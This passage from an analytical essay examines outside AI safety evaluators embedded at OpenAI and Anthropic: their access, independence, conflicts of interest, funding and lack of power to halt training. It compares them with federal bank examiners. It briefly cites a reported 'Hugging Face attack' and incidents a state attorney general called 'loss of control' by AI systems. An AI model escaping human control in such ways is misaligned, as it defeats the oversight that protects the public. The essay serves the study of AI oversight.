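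The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a serious gap. A model can behave dangerously before it is released, and some models are never released. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, but readers of the published report won't know what Transluce found in the unreleased model.

METR's agreement covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. Within the access OpenAI grants, METR will set its own priorities and look for bad behaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. Mother Jones points out that OpenAI admitted in a footnote that the assessment will be narrower than METR had proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying the same questions would have.

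Goodfire's work is different because its interpretability researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training runs, and OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience for their findings. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this looks a lot like contract work. It is mostly hazard remediation, so donors have no reason to pay for it. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire will publish what it discovers, which may also help other developers.

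Few people outside OpenAI think the agreements fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to act without being forced to, but notes that the company tied the programme to the White House Accord and didn't mention the stronger September pledge.

Pravda.ru's *Independent researchers claim OpenAI communication protocols hinder deep safety audits*, which draws on NPR's reporting, covers criticism of how OpenAI works with outside evaluators and the company's response. Tomek Korbak, who was the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack and has since left OpenAI, says the company is treating auditors as contractors hired for particular tasks. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, objects that evaluators can't read the company's internal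 chat, where employees might discuss problems informally. OpenAI replies that the industry has no established standard for embedded evaluation, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. The lack of a standard is a fair reason to start small, but it does little to justify offering less than a competitor had announced a month earlier.

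### The dispute over METR's independence

Gyges published his essay four days after Amodei proposed embedded evaluators, with METR as an example. He argues that METR isn't independent of Anthropic, doesn't have enough staff, and that Anthropic can take away any authority it has. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has also criticised METR's links to people and investors connected with Anthropic, according to El Destape.

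METR itself disclosed many of its personal links to AI companies. Gyges quotes its statement that some staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks an accounting firm with comparable ties to a client would probably have to decline the audit.

The financial link is less direct. Gyges reports that Coefficient Giving funded a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, and that the programme gave METR $10 million. Coefficient's main funders have invested in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that everyone expected the money to reach METR, but says he can't prove it.

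These facts show that the people who fund, staff and receive METR's evaluations know one another, but not that anyone has changed a finding. METR says it mitigates conflicts of interest where it can and discloses the rest in its reports. Its president, Chris Painter, told reporters that METR is accountable to "the public and the public's well-being". This is a statement of intent, since the public can't remove Painter or cut METR's budget. Better evidence of that accountability came in November, when METR doubted Anthropic's judgement about its warning threshold and revealed how much evidence Anthropic had removed.

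A stricter rule would be hard to follow, because few people can assess a frontier model and many of them have worked at a developer. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Accountancy has far more qualified people, so a firm with a conflict can easily hand the job to another firm. METR could still do some of what accountants do, such as keeping anyone with a close personal tie to Anthropic off the team that evaluates it, or asking an outside firm to review METR's conflicts, as Gyges suggests.

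His point about numbers is also strong. METR has told the press that it has about 35 employees. Six people at Anthropic are roughly a quarter of METR's listed technical staff, if all six come from that group. METR has also agreed to one assessment at OpenAI and provisionally to another. Six people can examine a few important questions well, but they can't keep track of everything that Anthropic's 5,000 or more employees do.

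### Access, publication, dismissal and power

Donations can pay evaluators to test models the public can already use, but developers decide who may examine training runs, internal agents and unreleased models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluations of models since 2023. METR worked with the developer on twelve of them. It did the other three without the developer's involvement, all on models from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba (which makes Qwen) that anyone could download.

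An evaluator also needs to keep its access long enough to report unwelcome findings. Even an evaluator the developer doesn't pay has a reason to be lenient, because it wants access again in the future. Transluce, for example, hopes for deeper access to OpenAI in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. If Transluce's first report is harsh, OpenAI could offer it less access without explaining why. Donors may add to the pressure, since an evaluator that has lost access has a harder time raising money.

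The agreements give the evaluators some protection. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, or directly to the committee. OpenAI's protocols also cover disclosure of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. But OpenAI can still decline a second assessment, and Gyges argues that Anthropic could remove METR. METR is protected mainly by the embarrassment its removal would cause Anthropic, which has just sold shares to the public and praised outside scrutiny.

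Power is the hardest thing to give an outside evaluator. If METR thought a training run at Anthropic was dangerous, it could warn the staff and, after any redactions, the public, but it couldn't stop the run. Anthropic announced the delay in training its next model on 30 November, 25 days after METR's report on the speed of the company's progress. The report may have contributed to the delay, but the timing doesn't show that it did, because Amodei had been calling for a slower pace since September.

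Anthropic and Amodei have both compared embedded evaluators with bank supervisors. American supervisors have long stationed examiners inside the largest banks. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, covers nearly all its costs with compulsory fees from those banks. A bank that dislikes an examiner can't withhold its fees or dismiss the examiner. The law lets examiners inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its staff under oath. The agency can order a bank to stop a dangerous practice, fine it, or remove its executives.

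| What an evaluator needs | METR at Anthropic | Federal bank examiners |
|---|---|---|
| Salary | Donors | Compulsory fees |
| Access | By agreement | By law |
| Freedom to publish | Wide, with some redactions | Very little |
| Security from dismissal | Anthropic's reputation | The bank can't remove them |
| Power | Persuasion and publicity | Orders, fines and removals |

METR is more open than bank examiners, whose reports are confidential, so the public may learn that a bank was weak only when it fails. In its 2023 review of the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank, the Federal Reserve reported that its supervisors had 31 unresolved findings against the bank when it failed. The supervisors had the access and legal power that METR lacks, and still didn't force the bank to fix its problems in time. If outsiders had been able to read those findings, they might have pressed the bank to act sooner,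 although publishing them could also have started a run on the bank.

Compulsory fees don't guarantee independence either. A 2011 Senate investigation found that Washington Mutual, the largest bank to fail in American history, had supplied 12 to 15 percent of the budget of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. The regulator had been reluctant to act against it. Banks could also switch regulators by changing charters, which gave each agency a reason to keep its largest payers happy. Two or three frontier developers would supply most of the money in any similar scheme for AI, so a regulator would need funding that could withstand the loss of any one company.

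For now, governments hold most of the power to punish AI developers. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in the same week the company announced its evaluators. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". An evaluator's public report could help a state decide what to investigate, and a court could demand evidence that the evaluator had to leave out. Donors can therefore pay for findings that states and courts have the power to use. However, a developer that expects its evaluators' work to end up in court may let them see less.

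### What free evaluation saves the developers

Donors save Anthropic very little by paying METR's staff. At $600,000 each, six researchers cost $3.6 million a year. Anthropic spent that much on compute in less than two hours in early 2026. The eleven-week study of Anthropic's research speed would have cost about $320,000 in salaries at the same pay.

The developer should arguably have paid, since its models create the need for the checks and it benefits from them. OpenAI says in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that outside assessments validate its safety claims, protect against blind spots and build trust. A business would normally pay for these benefits. A favourable report from METR might reassure a large customer or an investor, and the developer's shareholders would gain from work that a foundation had funded.

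METR refuses developers' money to protect its own judgement, which doesn't mean it has decided that they owe nothing. If Anthropic wanted to bear the cost, it could give $3.6 million a year to a public body that supports evaluators and let that body choose the recipients. METR might still refuse a share, because its rule covers gifts made at the direction of developers' employees, but other evaluators could use the money.

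The small sums also make it unlikely that METR's work has crowded out much spending by Anthropic. Published findings may even lead the company to spend more, as in the earlier model.

The saving would matter more if embedded evaluation grew to the size its supporters want. Fifty evaluators at each of ten developers would cost $300 million a year, at least half of what ChinaTalk estimates Western donors now give to the whole field. If donors paid this, they couldn't spend the money on research that no company has a reason to fund. Free evaluators could also make it harder for paid ones to start, because a firm that charges $2 million for an audit can't easily compete with a respected nonprofit that charges nothing. Illinois will need many more auditors when its requirement begins in 2028.

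### If the donors stopped paying

At $600,000 per person, METR's 35 employees would cost $21 million a year, so $71 million could fund them for a little over three years, assuming donors pay what they promised and METR doesn't grow. METR would probably have time to look for other funders. A smaller evaluator on a one-year grant might have to abandon an assessment partway through.

Nothing in the arrangements would oblige Anthropic or OpenAI to replace the lost money. Anthropic could continue to offer six desks and laptops even if no evaluators were left to use them. It could also offer to pay METR directly, which would keep the team together but give the company influence over it through money as well as access. METR could limit the damage by asking for several years' pay in advance and publishing the contract, but it would still have to abandon the rule that its critics already consider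 too weak.

Governments could take over some of the cost, since the UK's AI Security Institute and the European AI Office already pay METR for part of its work, but they couldn't quickly take over all of it. METR alone is assumed to cost $21 million a year, more than twice the annual budget of the American agency that tests frontier models. A pool of compulsory fees would solve more of the problem, but legislators would have to create it before the donors left, because evaluators who lose their salaries can usually find better-paid jobs at the companies they used to examine.
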